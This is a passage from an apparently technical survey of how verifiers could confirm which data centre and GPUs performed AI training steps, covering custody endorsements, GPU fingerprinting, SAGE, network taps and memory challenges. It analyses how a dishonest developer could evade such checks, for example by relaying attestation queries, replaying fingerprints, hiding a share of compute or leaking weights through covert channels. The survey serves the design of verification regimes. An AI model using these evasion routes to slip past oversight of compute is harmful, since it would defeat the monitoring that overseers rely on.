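The estimated total for one check is roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the Google Cloud figures. With the bare-metal figure for TDX, the total is 1.6 to 1.9 seconds. That is too slow to repeat at every step of a large run, but an hourly check would add very little time. Repeated checks would also detect a server that had restarted with a different hypervisor.

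Availability is a greater obstacle than speed. Of the five cloud providers the researchers compared, only Google offered everything needed for both arrangements on Intel TDX. Providers must also issue certificates for their TPMs, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* warns that some may not want to expose these internal details.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has a simpler design that does not need a TPM. In a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), the owner of a server, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement about the server's identifier. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a format that amounts to

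endorsement = signature(platform identifier, owner's name, start date, end date)

The attestation evidence contains the same platform identifier, so the verifier only has to find an endorsement that matches it and check the signature.

The provider needs to know which identifiers to endorse. Each Intel processor has a permanent registration number, which the provider records in its inventory before installing the server. When the server first starts, it generates the platform identifier. Intel then signs a manifest that links this identifier to the processors' registration numbers. If the provider later sells the server, it can factory-reset the machine, which generates a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

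The endorsement contains no address. The owner's name is usually an internet domain, such as a cloud company's, so the verifier learns who owns the server but not which building it is in. An owner with several data centres could move the server between them without invalidating the endorsement. This may not matter to a cloud customer, but inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits the number of chips at each site would also need evidence of the server's location.

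An endorsement can also remain valid after the situation it describes has changed. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so an issuer who needs to withdraw one early has to revoke the certificate behind it, which may cover other servers too. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, describes an operator who secretly removes an endorsed server from its data centre. The server keeps its identifier and can still produce valid evidence from anywhere until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records.

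DCEA has the same weakness, because the TPM and its certificate move with the server. The design assumes that the provider clears the sensitive keys before a server leaves. Its advantage over POE is that it can detect a modified hypervisor on a bare-metal server, whereas a POE remains valid whatever software the host runs. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach conclude that neither is sufficient alone, and the two could work together.

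By May 2026, Intel had released the first version of a tool for POE. It extracted a server's identifiers but did not yet generate signed endorsements, according to forum moderator Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. The draft format from July 2026 has a section for existing implementations but lists none. Intel also plans to include the endorsement in the attestation evidence itself, so providers have some reason to wait before building a separate system to distribute it.

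### Google's registry and the human witnesses

Google was quicker to release a working check. The Ritual employee's post described Google's work as still under way, but customers could use the check by August 2026. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the verifier takes the processor's identifier from its Intel certificate and looks it up in a public registry of Google's servers. In Google's example, the record contains a region, "us-central1", and the date Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates.

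The check also identifies the individual virtual machine. Google hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number, and puts the hash in a field of the TDX report. A verifier that knows which numbers to expect can therefore tell one virtual machine's report from another's. The check does not identify the building or rack, and the date in the registry may be months old.

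Flashbots has already added Google's check to its verification software but would prefer POE, which any hosting provider could adopt. Microsoft and Amazon also identify their clouds in attestations, but in their own formats.

The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of blockchain companies, instead sends people to look at the machines. At its first ceremony, five servers at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb answered random challenges while several members checked the reports and compared the results, according to zkVerify (2025), a participant. The alliance has also specified a level based on DCEA and another with continuous monitoring, but by about mid-2026 only the human witnessing was in operation.

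| Scheme | Who vouches for the server | What the verifier learns | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The provider, through TPM certificates | The provider and, on bare metal, the host software | Prototype |
| POE | The owner or a delegate | The owner | Draft format and a tool that extracts identifiers |
| Google's check | Google | The cloud region and the virtual machine | In use by August |
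| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses | The provider that controls the server | Witnesses only, by mid-year |

The Ritual employee objects in the post that this method does not scale because witnesses have to verify each processor separately. Verifying a cluster of 2,048 nodes would be a lot of work, but an inspector who only wants to detect cheating can visit a random sample of nodes, as in the spot-checks of training segments. The developer must not find out which nodes were chosen in time to bring in the right servers for the visit.

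### When the prover owns the data centre

DCEA relies on the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". This suits the uses its designers had in mind, such as a bank that processes its customers' data on a rented server. The customers may distrust the bank, but the cloud provider gains little by helping it cheat. But AI developers may train their models in their own data centres. If Google had to prove where it trained Gemini, the entry in the data centre's registry would be Google's own statement.

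A developer in this position could certify a TPM in an undeclared building or enter a false region in a registry. It could also report a server's location truthfully, then open the server and try to obtain the processor's signing key. With that key, it could answer the verifier's questions from another computer while the server did something else. The custody endorsement would still be accurate about who held the server. DCEA would not prevent this either, because the developer could combine a forged CPU report with genuine quotes from the TPM. The protocol's proof assumes no physical tampering, but an owner who wants to cheat has the opportunity to tamper.

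A rented cluster is a better fit, and Google's check could already be useful to a buyer of outsourced training. If the contract requires the seller to train on Google Cloud in a particular region, the registry gives the buyer evidence from a company other than the seller. But the economic argument for trusting the provider weakens as the customer grows, because a provider that earns much of its revenue from one developer has a reason to protect that developer. Under a treaty, the state could also pressure the provider, just as it could pressure a chipmaker. The Ritual employee's post similarly argues that a cloud company's reputation is a reason to trust it only within a particular legal and business setting.

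The verifier could replace the provider with an inspectorate. The POE format already lets someone other than the owner issue an endorsement. This feature is meant for the owner's convenience, but an inspectorate could use it to sign endorsements that name the developer as the owner. The inspectorate could set each endorsement to expire at the next inspection. If the developer factory-reset the server before then, the server would lose its endorsement, and the verifier would notice.

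The inspectorate would also have to prevent tampering between visits. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify servers outside the cloud if they had tamper-evident enclosures and logged intrusions. Much of the security would then come from the enclosure.

Inspectors also need to know that the server in front of them is the one answering their queries. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025), an IETF draft, proposes that an auditor connect directly to the device through a link such as a USB cable or a serial console. This resembles the hardwired channel that Parno wanted in 2008. A cable to the server's ordinary software would not be enough, because that software could forward the query to another machine. The draft expired in November 2025 without a successor.

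### From the CPU to the GPUs

The DCEA prototype has no GPU. To locate GPU 7,003, a verifier would have to combine DCEA with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU. Even then, a dishonest host could forward the session's data to a GPU elsewhere. The added delay might make forwarding impractical for training, although nobody seems to have tested this.

DCEA's hypervisor check could help against a host that presents a software imitation of a GPU. A verifier could approve only a hypervisor that connects virtual machines to physical devices, and the sealed TPM key would stop working if the developer replaced that hypervisor. The verifier would still need to know that the physical device was a real GPU.

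Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for Apple's users, shows that companies can combine most of these parts in a large service. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a version on Google Cloud that uses Intel TDX, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and open-source host software. Apple makes the privacy promises and Google owns the data centres, so the owner is a separate company, as DCEA requires. The service runs finished models and does not have to account for a training run.

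Many GPU servers also lack a suitable CPU. Google's provenance check covers Intel TDX, but its new G4 confidential GPU machines use AMD processors. POE is likewise limited to Intel, and AMD had announced no equivalent by about mid-2026.

GPUs could have their own custody endorsements, in which an owner or inspector signs a statement that a particular GPU is in a particular server. But anyone who copied the GPU's device key could still use it to impersonate the GPU from another building.

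## Recognising a chip by its physical behaviour

A chip is much harder to copy than its device key. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same design, and ordinary programs can measure some of them. Several researchers have therefore tried to recognise GPUs by how they behave, without relying on a key that the maker installed.

A verifier may want to know what model a GPU is, which individual chip it is, or whether that chip did a particular piece of work. A test can fully answer one of these questions without helping to answer the others.

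### Timing memory from every part of the chip

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, covers the case where a customer rents a GPU without attestation and wants to know whether the provider has swapped it. "Unprivileged" means that the customer only needs permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU.

A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and a B200 has 148 of them. They share a memory system spread across the chip, so some SMs are further than others from a given piece of data. The probe measures the delays this causes.

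1. The probe starts a small program on each SM and makes the SMs take turns, so that only one uses the memory at a time.
2. That SM follows a chain of reads in which each result gives the address of the next, so the GPU cannot fetch several at once. The reads bypass the SM's private cache.
3. The SM counts the clock cycles on the GPU's own clock and divides by the number of reads.

The probe outputs a table with one latency for each SM and memory region. Another program summarises repeated measurements as averages and variances, then hashes this summary, the raw data, the settings and the probe's code into a small certificate. A verifier without a GPU can check the hashes and compare the summary with one recorded earlier.

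The hashes show that nobody has changed the summary since it was hashed, but not that a GPU produced it. This gap hardly matters to customers who run the probe on their own. Under a treaty, however, the developer would run the probe, and Alpay and Alpay describe no nonce that would stop the developer from submitting an old table with a little noise added.

Chips of one model differ partly because Nvidia disables faulty streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An H200 has 132 working SMs out of 144, and the disabled ones vary from chip to chip. But when Fan, Zhao and colleagues mapped 28 H200s in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026), 23 had the same mix of cluster sizes. A fingerprint therefore has to rely on finer differences than that mix.

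### From the model to the individual chip

Alpay and Alpay rented five different GPU models. The probe clearly distinguished the three data-centre models. The V100's memory behaved as a single unit. The H200's SMs fell into two groups of 66, and SMs took about 31 extra cycles to reach memory on the other side. The B200's SMs fell into two groups of 74, one for each of the two pieces of silicon in the package.

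There is less evidence about individual chips. Alpay and Alpay compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. After removing differences in average speed, they matched each SM to the one with the most similar timings among all the others. All 358 SMs matched one on the same GPU. But the GPUs were different products, so this result doesn't show how accurately the method can tell one RTX 5090 from another. Alpay and Alpay leave that question to earlier research.

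*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares two cards of the same model. Their average latencies differed by only 0.3 cycles out of about 278, but their patterns of latency across the streaming multiprocessors had a correlation of just 0.63, and a classifier always told the cards apart. Two cards are enough to show that such differences exist, but too few to show how often two chips in a large cluster would look alike.

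The largest test, on 24 H200s, used a different method. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, make threads on all of a GPU's SMs race to increase a shared counter. The number each thread reads shows its place in the race, and the order varies from chip to chip. A seed from the verifier determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a GPU is sold, someone would run this test with many seeds and store the fingerprints for later comparison.

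One run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. With so few GPUs, the 95% confidence interval for the second result extends down to 98.5%. At a 1.5% error rate, a single check of a 16,384-GPU cluster would misidentify about 250 GPUs. The cluster would also have 134 million pairs of chips that might resemble each other, compared with 276 pairs in the test. Tee and Happel expect that larger groups will need more runs per check.

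### Stability and location

Alpay and Alpay kept the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and repeated the probe about once a minute. An SM's latency typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every table correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher. The median temperature was 62°C, but they did not test a range of temperatures.

In the L40 experiments, Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise individual SMs from timings taken while the card was idle. Under load, the program was right only 8.5% of the time, and recalibration raised its accuracy to 91.4%. Each SM's average timing had barely moved, but the finer details had changed. A fingerprint that relies on those details would need separate records of the chip when idle and when busy.

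The topology certificate can also include a location, based on how quickly the machine responds to signals from known places. For the B200, measurements from 168 devices around the world placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. However, the signals reached a network port on the host, not the GPU, and the GPU's own clock timed the memory reads. A host in the right city could therefore forward the probe to the enrolled GPU in another country and return the correct latency table. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay because a substitute GPU would have a different table, but this relay would use the enrolled GPU.

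### A key made from the silicon

A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses manufacturing variation to identify a device. According to *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025), the idea dates to 2002, when Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through a token filled with randomly placed particles and used the speckle pattern as an identifier. That year, Gassend and colleagues proposed using variations in silicon.

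A chip can use a PUF to regenerate a secret key whenever it needs it, instead of storing it. This makes the key harder to steal, especially since probing the chip tends to destroy the physical variations that the key comes from. But temperature, voltage and ageing can flip some bits of the PUF's output, and a key with one wrong bit produces useless signatures. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes choosing the most stable bits when a device is enrolled.

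*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year research programme to build signing hardware of this kind. Adding a PUF to existing GPUs through software is also difficult. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) considered using GPU-based PUFs to generate random numbers, but found that the known methods required a reset or relied on features an attacker could control, such as the supply voltage.

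A PUF key would still need a certificate, so the verifier would have to trust the certifier just as with Nvidia's fused keys.

### SAGE: timing the code itself

SAGE checks what code a GPU is running, without any key in the GPU. A trusted program on the same server's CPU sends a random challenge, and the GPU runs a checking program that computes a checksum over its own code. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the checking program to use the whole GPU as efficiently as they could. If an attacker adds instructions to hide a change, the checksum should be wrong or arrive late.

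On an Nvidia A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the limit was 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction in the loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds. About 0.5% of runs of the unmodified checksum would also exceed the limit, and the verifier would repeat them.

This version lacked a defence against an attacker who computes the checksum from a clean copy of the code while running an altered one. With that defence, the program used only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, which left room for extra instructions. Ivanov and colleagues restored full performance by adding an inner loop, but the CPU then needed 8 to 39 minutes to verify the result. They believe Nvidia could solve the problem with an instruction that clears the GPU's instruction cache.

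After a successful check, the GPU and the CPU program agree on a secret key. The verified code then checks the hash of the user's program and calls it directly, so no other program can take its place. The user's program runs at its normal speed.

SAGE provides evidence about the work but not about which chip did it, because any A100 would return the same checksum in about the same time. Like WarpGuard, it also depends on a trusted GPU driver.

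A faster GPU could compute the checksum early and use the spare time to cover a network delay. Ivanov and colleagues reply that a verifier can check the GPUs in a server from fastest to slowest and keep each one under control. To guard against a GPU in another server, they suggest shortening the checksum until the margin is smaller than the network delay. The margin in their test was 2.3 milliseconds, longer than a message usually takes to cross a data centre and return. A successor GPU that was 10% faster would save about another 50 milliseconds.

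### Signs that a GPU is busy

*Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) proposes a simpler check called GPU profiling. Software records how much memory and processing capacity a job uses, up to ten times a second, and a verifier compares the record with one from a reference run. The paper does not test this method. A developer who controls the machine could falsify the readings, and a hidden run of a similar model would probably produce a similar record.

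Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, send a GPU puzzles and time its answers instead of relying on the machine's own readings. The answers arrive later if the GPU is busy with something else. In one test they filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later asked for a hash that depended on it. When the data was moved to the server's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer.

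Continuously running puzzles increased power use and slowed a language model on the same GPU. The memory test had little effect on either, but it occupied most of the memory. Monfared and colleagues have not calculated how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

Such tests could help a verifier confirm that a supposedly idle GPU is idle. They do not reveal what a busy GPU is computing or which chip it is. Monfared and colleagues also mix in a fingerprint based on rounding errors, but this is the same for every GPU of a given model. They call it "not a secure binding".

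| Method | Model | Individual chip | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency table | Distinguished the models tested | Distinguished two L40s | No evidence |
| Counter race | Not tested | Distinguished 24 H200s | No evidence |
| PUF key | Only if the certificate states it | Yes, if someone certified the key honestly | Only what the chip's software signs |
| SAGE | Assumed in advance | No evidence | Which code started |
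| Profiling and puzzles | Yes, with the rounding fingerprint | No evidence | How busy the GPU was |

### Fingerprinting a chip during training

To tie step 41,200 to GPU 7,003, a designer would have to combine a fingerprint of the individual chip with evidence about the work. One approach would be to make the fingerprint depend on the result of the step:

seed = H(verifier's nonce, Merkle root of the GPU's results)

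The GPU would run the fingerprinting function with this seed as soon as it finished its share of the step. It could not produce the fingerprint earlier because it would not have the seed. The same program would have to compute the results and the fingerprint without returning control to the host. Otherwise, the host could take the results from one GPU and the fingerprint from another. SAGE's direct call from verified code might meet this requirement, if it worked reliably on current GPUs.

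The verifier would also have to know the correct fingerprint for a seed that nobody could predict. Tee and Happel's verifier can check only seeds that someone tried on the chip before it was sold. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (2023) describes a possible solution for a different type of accelerator. A PUF's response determines a random path through the device's memory, the device hashes the memory along that path, and a verifier with a mathematical model of the PUF repeats the calculation. But a model accurate enough to check a chip can also imitate it, so the verifier would have to keep the model secret.

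The verifier could instead wait for the Merkle root and then send a seed from the stored list. This would require no model, but the link between the results and the fingerprint would depend entirely on the verified code, as it would with a signature from a device key.

The time added to training depends on how often the verifier checks. The counter race takes 2.9 seconds and measuring a full latency table on a B200 takes about 2.5, while a training step takes about a second. Running the race after every step would make training almost four times as long. Running it once an hour would add only 0.08%, if all the GPUs ran it together, since one paused GPU can hold up the whole cluster. As with other spot-checks, the verifier would have to choose the times at random.

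### Imitation, ageing and enrolment

A fingerprint is better than a key only if nobody can reproduce it without the chip. The latency table looks easy to imitate. On the L40, a formula with one number per SM and one per memory region explained 87% of the variation, and one more term raised this to 98%. A developer with access to the chip could also record the table.

The counter race seems harder to predict, but Tee and Happel acknowledge that nobody has yet ruled out simulating it. They call for repeated attempts to break it, and suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some secret. A developer who could imitate all the known functions could still fail a check that used a secret one.

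Speed also matters here because Tee and Happel want to use the response time to verify a chip's location. A 1% faster version of the race would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 kilometres away and back.

Tee and Happel have not yet tested how the fingerprints change with temperature, transport, restarts or years of use. They suggest recording each chip's fingerprint under a range of conditions, or modelling the changes and correcting for them. A verifier could also accept looser matches, but this would make it easier for a similar chip to pass.

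The test used eight runs per seed to enrol each GPU. At that rate, enrolling enough seeds to use a new one every day for five years would take about 12 hours per GPU, or about 190,000 GPU-hours for a cluster of 16,384. GPUs already in data centres would need enrolment on site, with the same precautions against forwarded queries as any other inspection. New GPU models would also need calibration. Alpay and Başaran's program for recognising SMs on an L40 did no better than chance when applied to an RTX 5090.

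Enrolment also means that the verifier has to trust the register of fingerprints instead of the chipmaker's keys. Whoever keeps the register could enter a false record, and a developer who obtained a copy could answer the verifier's questions without the chip. An inspectorate could run the enrolment itself and keep the seeds secret until it used them. But the GPU has to receive the seeds during enrolment, so the inspectorate would also need to control the machine that performs the measurements.

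## Network taps and attested network cards as outside witnesses

A GPU can be identified by a key or a fingerprint, but its responses still pass through a server that the developer controls. A verifier can avoid relying on that server by putting a device on the network cables. Servers that train a large model together have to exchange gradients at every step, and the device can record hashes of this traffic without any help from the GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use this network anchor as an outside witness.

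### One gradient exchange

Suppose GPU 7,003, in node 17, has just calculated its gradients for one layer in step 41,200 and now has to combine them with the other nodes' gradients.

1. NCCL, Nvidia's software library for communication between GPUs, divides the gradients into pieces and adds each piece to a partial sum from another node.
2. The network card puts the new partial sum into packets and sends them to the next node over optical fibre. Each packet also carries addresses, a sequence number and a checksum.
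3. A splitter, which is simply two glass fibres fused together, diverts 5% or 10% of the light to the tap. The rest continues to the next node.
4. The tap discards the parts of each packet that vary between transmissions, such as the sequence number, and hashes the gradients in blocks of, for example, 64 kilobytes.
5. The tap combines the hashes into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the verifier.

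Months later, the verifier challenges step 41,200 and picks some of the numbers in the exchange. The developer loads the saved weights and re-runs the step, which must reproduce the same bytes. For each number, the developer supplies one Merkle path to the root the GPU published and another to the root the tap recorded. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that the number appears under both roots, at the position in the traffic given by the training specification.

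Hashing in blocks keeps this proof small. If the tap had hashed a one-gigabyte exchange in one piece, the proof would have to repeat the entire hash, which takes about 10¹¹ constraints. With 64-kilobyte blocks, the proof repeats the hash of only one block, which takes about 7.6 million constraints.

A match shows that these bytes crossed this cable when the tap recorded them, so the developer cannot have invented the step afterwards. But node 17 could have forwarded results from another machine. To rule this out, the verifier needs taps on every cable into node 17, including those for storage and management, and someone has to check for hidden cables and radio links. Any forwarded results would then appear in the recordings as traffic that the declared step does not account for. If there is no such traffic, the evidence would tie the work to the eight GPUs in node 17, though not to GPU 7,003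 in particular.

### A tap or a network card

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two kinds of anchor. The stronger is a passive tap that the verifier owns and installs. The other is the developer's own programmable network card, which hashes the traffic itself and signs the root hash with its device key. They recommend the card for early adopters and the tap for any agreement that has to withstand a well-resourced opponent.

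The verifier relies on physical security to stop the developer from replacing the tap, rerouting the cable or sending false hashes in the tap's name. The tap also creates a risk for the developer, because the verifier's device handles confidential gradients and could leak them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting another splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier. The developer can then recompute every hash and confirm that the tap sends nothing else, but cannot alter the verifier's copy, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Their device would sit between the data centre and the outside world, and they leave taps inside the cluster to later work. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

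Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that many short links inside a cluster have too little light to spare for a tap's splitter. Losing even 10% of the light would measurably increase failures across a large fleet, and one failed link can interrupt a whole training run. For most clusters, Cankaya expects the lowest practical place for a tap to be between the switches that connect directly to servers and the next layer of switches. Taps there would miss traffic between servers on the same switch, so they could not isolate node 17. Placing taps lower might mean replacing the optical parts at both ends of each link, at about 1% of the data centre's cost.

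A network card avoids the optical problem, and many clusters already have suitable ones. But it has the same weaknesses as an attested GPU. The developer can open it, try to extract its key, or have a genuine card in another building respond in place of the one in node 17. The verifier would need a custody endorsement for the card as well as for the server.

The card's keys also have to last through a run of several months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that nobody has yet specified how a card should deliver signed roots continuously, change its signing key or respond when its certificate is revoked. Suppose someone extracts a card's key in the eighth week. If the verifier received each root as the card produced it, the roots from the first seven weeks are still good evidence. If the developer stored them and handed them over at the end, the verifier cannot tell which ones are forgeries.

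### Hashing at 400 gigabits per second

A fast link between servers carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, and the anchor has to hash all of it at that rate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how fast several devices compute SHA-256, a standard hash function.

| Device | Hashing speed | Share of a full 400 Gb/s link | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia BlueField-3 card | About 10 GB/s | 20% | Software on the card's processor |
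| Marvell OCTEON 10 | 12–25 GB/s | 24–50% | On sale |
| Nvidia BlueField-4 card | About 40 GB/s | 80% | Projection |
| Dedicated FPGA | Over 100 GB/s | Over 200% | Design target |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that any of the last three devices could keep up with a large cluster, but by their figures only the FPGA can hash all the traffic on a link running at full capacity. The others might keep up if the link is often idle and they have enough memory to store the bursts.

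An FPGA-based tap looks achievable. Cankaya estimates that hashing 400 gigabits per second with SHA-3, a newer hash function, would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA costing about $4,000. Stock exchanges already use FPGA-based taps to record trading. There is not yet an open design with formally verified circuits and a tamper-evident case, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem.

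The number of links is a bigger difficulty than the speed of each. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 GPUs has about 205 terabits per second of capacity to other units. Cankaya proposes a splitter on every fibre and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the hashing equipment. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. The developer could not predict which gradients the tap would record, and even a small sample of gradients is distinctive enough to identify the batch of data behind it. But the tap would miss most exchanges, so a verifier checking a particular exchange in step 41,200 would probably find no record of it.

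### Which bytes belong to which tensor

The verifier also has to match the recorded bytes to the developer's tensors. Suppose three nodes have gradients of 3, 5 and 1 for the same weight and add them up in a chain. The cable from node 1 to node 2 carries 3, and the cable from node 2 to node 3 carries 3 + 5. The tap on the second cable records 8, which is neither a node's gradient nor the total of 9. The developer has to reproduce the order of the additions as well as the gradients to explain it.

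The position of each number in the traffic depends on NCCL's settings, such as the buffer size and the number of threads, and Nvidia does not document the layout as a stable format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest three solutions:

- a modified version of NCCL with a fixed, published layout, which someone would have to update whenever Nvidia changed the original
- a small signed program between NCCL and the network card that gives the anchor a copy of the data in a standard order
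- a verifiable mode that Nvidia itself builds into NCCL.

They consider the three equally secure, but the signed program seems weaker. It runs on the developer's server, so the verifier would have to make sure that the copy matched the data the card sent.

A related problem is that software on the developer's server decides which network connection carries which exchange. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the anchor publish its own record of the connections and that the verifier reject the run if the developer's account of them differs.

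### The traffic inside a node

GPUs that share a matrix multiplication within a server exchange results over NVLink at every layer, and none of this traffic reaches a network tap or card. The developer could leave GPU 7,003 out of the step and have the other seven GPUs in its server do its share. If they produced the same numbers, the tap would record the same bytes, but slightly later.

NVLink is much faster than the cables between servers. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the deterministic setting cut bandwidth between H100s by 64%, to 169 gigabytes per second, which implies about 470 normally. A 400-gigabit tap handles 50 gigabytes per second, so one H100 would need more than nine taps and a server with eight would need about 75. Nvidia doubled NVLink's rated speed with Blackwell and doubled it again with Rubin. If actual bandwidth grew as much, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would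 need the capacity of about 2,700 taps.

Most NVLink connections are also copper, which rules out an optical splitter. Cankaya considers two alternatives. Nvidia could modify its NVLink switch chips to copy some traffic to a monitoring port. Or a maker of retimers, the chips that refresh electrical signals on long connections, could add such a port. A retimer would delay every message by at least about 60 nanoseconds. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

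The remaining option is a trusted component inside the GPU. It would have to:

1. hash data as it enters or leaves NVLink, at a point where the developer's programs cannot change it
2. keep up with the full traffic, or sample it at moments that the developer cannot predict
3. record the training step and the GPU at the other end
4. sign the result with the device key and the verifier's nonce.

If the hash that one GPU signed for outgoing data matched the hash that another signed for incoming data, the verifier would also have evidence that the two GPUs were connected. Nvidia's confidential computing has neither the interface nor the speed for this, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Hashing in ordinary GPU software would be too slow, since they put its speed on an H100 at 80 to 120 gigabytes per second. Blackwell's NVLink encryption already processes every byte at close to full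 speed, so dedicated hashing circuits seem feasible, but Nvidia would have to build them into a future chip.

If servers encrypt their traffic, a tap can hash only the encrypted bytes, and the developer needs the session keys to show later what those bytes contained. Cankaya points out that a trusted execution environment may hide those keys even from the server's owner and delete them after use. A verifier who wanted both attestation and taps would therefore have to require software that saved the keys.

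### MIRI's system for rivals

Cankaya also wrote a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that uses taps in a larger system for rival states, neither of which trusts chips that the other could have tampered with. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In MIRI's draft, both sides therefore need to trust only parts that both can inspect, such as glass splitters.

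The goal is to identify every forward pass (one run of data through a model) and determine which hardware ran it and when. The system would handle a user's request to a chatbot as follows.

1. A tap hashes everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes go to both sides, which record when they arrive.
3. The developer keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
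4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The developer delivers the matching data to an isolated facility on its own site, where three small clusters re-run the job. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust one of the clusters.
5. The facility releases a result only if all three clusters agree.

The re-run needs fast GPUs, which may themselves be untrustworthy. A simple trusted device therefore gives the GPU the inputs but not the output that the developer claimed, and compares the two outputs itself, so a compromised GPU cannot fake a match.

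The draft's method attributes work less precisely than its goal suggests. For inference, a tap would typically cover a few hundred GPUs, so it could show that the group had processed a request but not which GPU had. The recorded time is also approximate, because the developer may delay the hashes at random to stop the verifier's tap from leaking secrets through its timing.

Monitoring network traffic suits inference better than training. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a chatbot send out less than one gigabit of text per second, which a cheap network card could monitor. Training produces far more traffic between groups of servers, so the verifier would need either to install fast taps inside the cluster or to monitor traffic only where it enters and leaves the whole cluster. The second option could show that the cluster had received the data and sent out a model, but it might provide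 no evidence of an individual training step, such as step 41,200.

### A hidden 1%

Everything so far concerns work that the developer has declared. The verifier also has to rule out undeclared work, such as a second confidential virtual machine running beside the attested one. As Gloria Z points out, the isolation that protects each virtual machine also prevents it from detecting the other, so the attested machine's report would be the same whether or not the second one existed.

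In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden 1% would provide

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

and would reach the proposed treaty's strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations after

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The operator could use 100 GPUs full time or all 10,000 for about 14 minutes a day. Using the whole site for 28 hours during a supposed maintenance period would have the same result.

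If a verifier could inspect a random GPU at a random moment and always recognise undeclared work, 300 inspections would have a 95% chance of catching undeclared work that used 1% of GPU time. The hard part is recognising the work. Taps between servers help if the hidden job needs several servers, because its traffic would not match any declared job. But a 72-GPU rack could reach 10²⁴ operations in 161 days without sending any gradients outside the rack, even at 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU. Google's largest pods contain over 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

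The verifier could instead try to stop the results of hidden work from leaving. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the verifier records commitments to all traffic from the servers and checks how well a permitted computation can predict randomly chosen outputs. The amount of information it cannot predict is an upper limit on the amount hidden in the outputs. According to MIRI's draft, it is realistic to keep other hidden channels, such as radio signals and power lines, below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out the 810 gigabytes of weights in a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years.

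This limit does less to stop someone who keeps the hidden model in the data centre and only needs short answers from it. The developer could also send out the hidden model openly in place of the declared one. To prevent that, the verifier would have to check that the weights leaving the site came from the declared training steps, for example with zero-knowledge proofs.

None of this works for a data centre the verifier does not know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared sites out of their design, and the verifier would have to find them by other means, such as tracking chip sales.

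### Memory challenges and power readings

A hidden job needs memory, so the verifier can look for one with a memory challenge. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. If the server has replaced some of the data with a hidden model, it has to fetch the missing pieces from somewhere slower and may miss the deadline.

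According to MIRI's draft, reading a server's own main memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. With suitable software, the network card's response time varies by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. Nobody has demonstrated this over a network.

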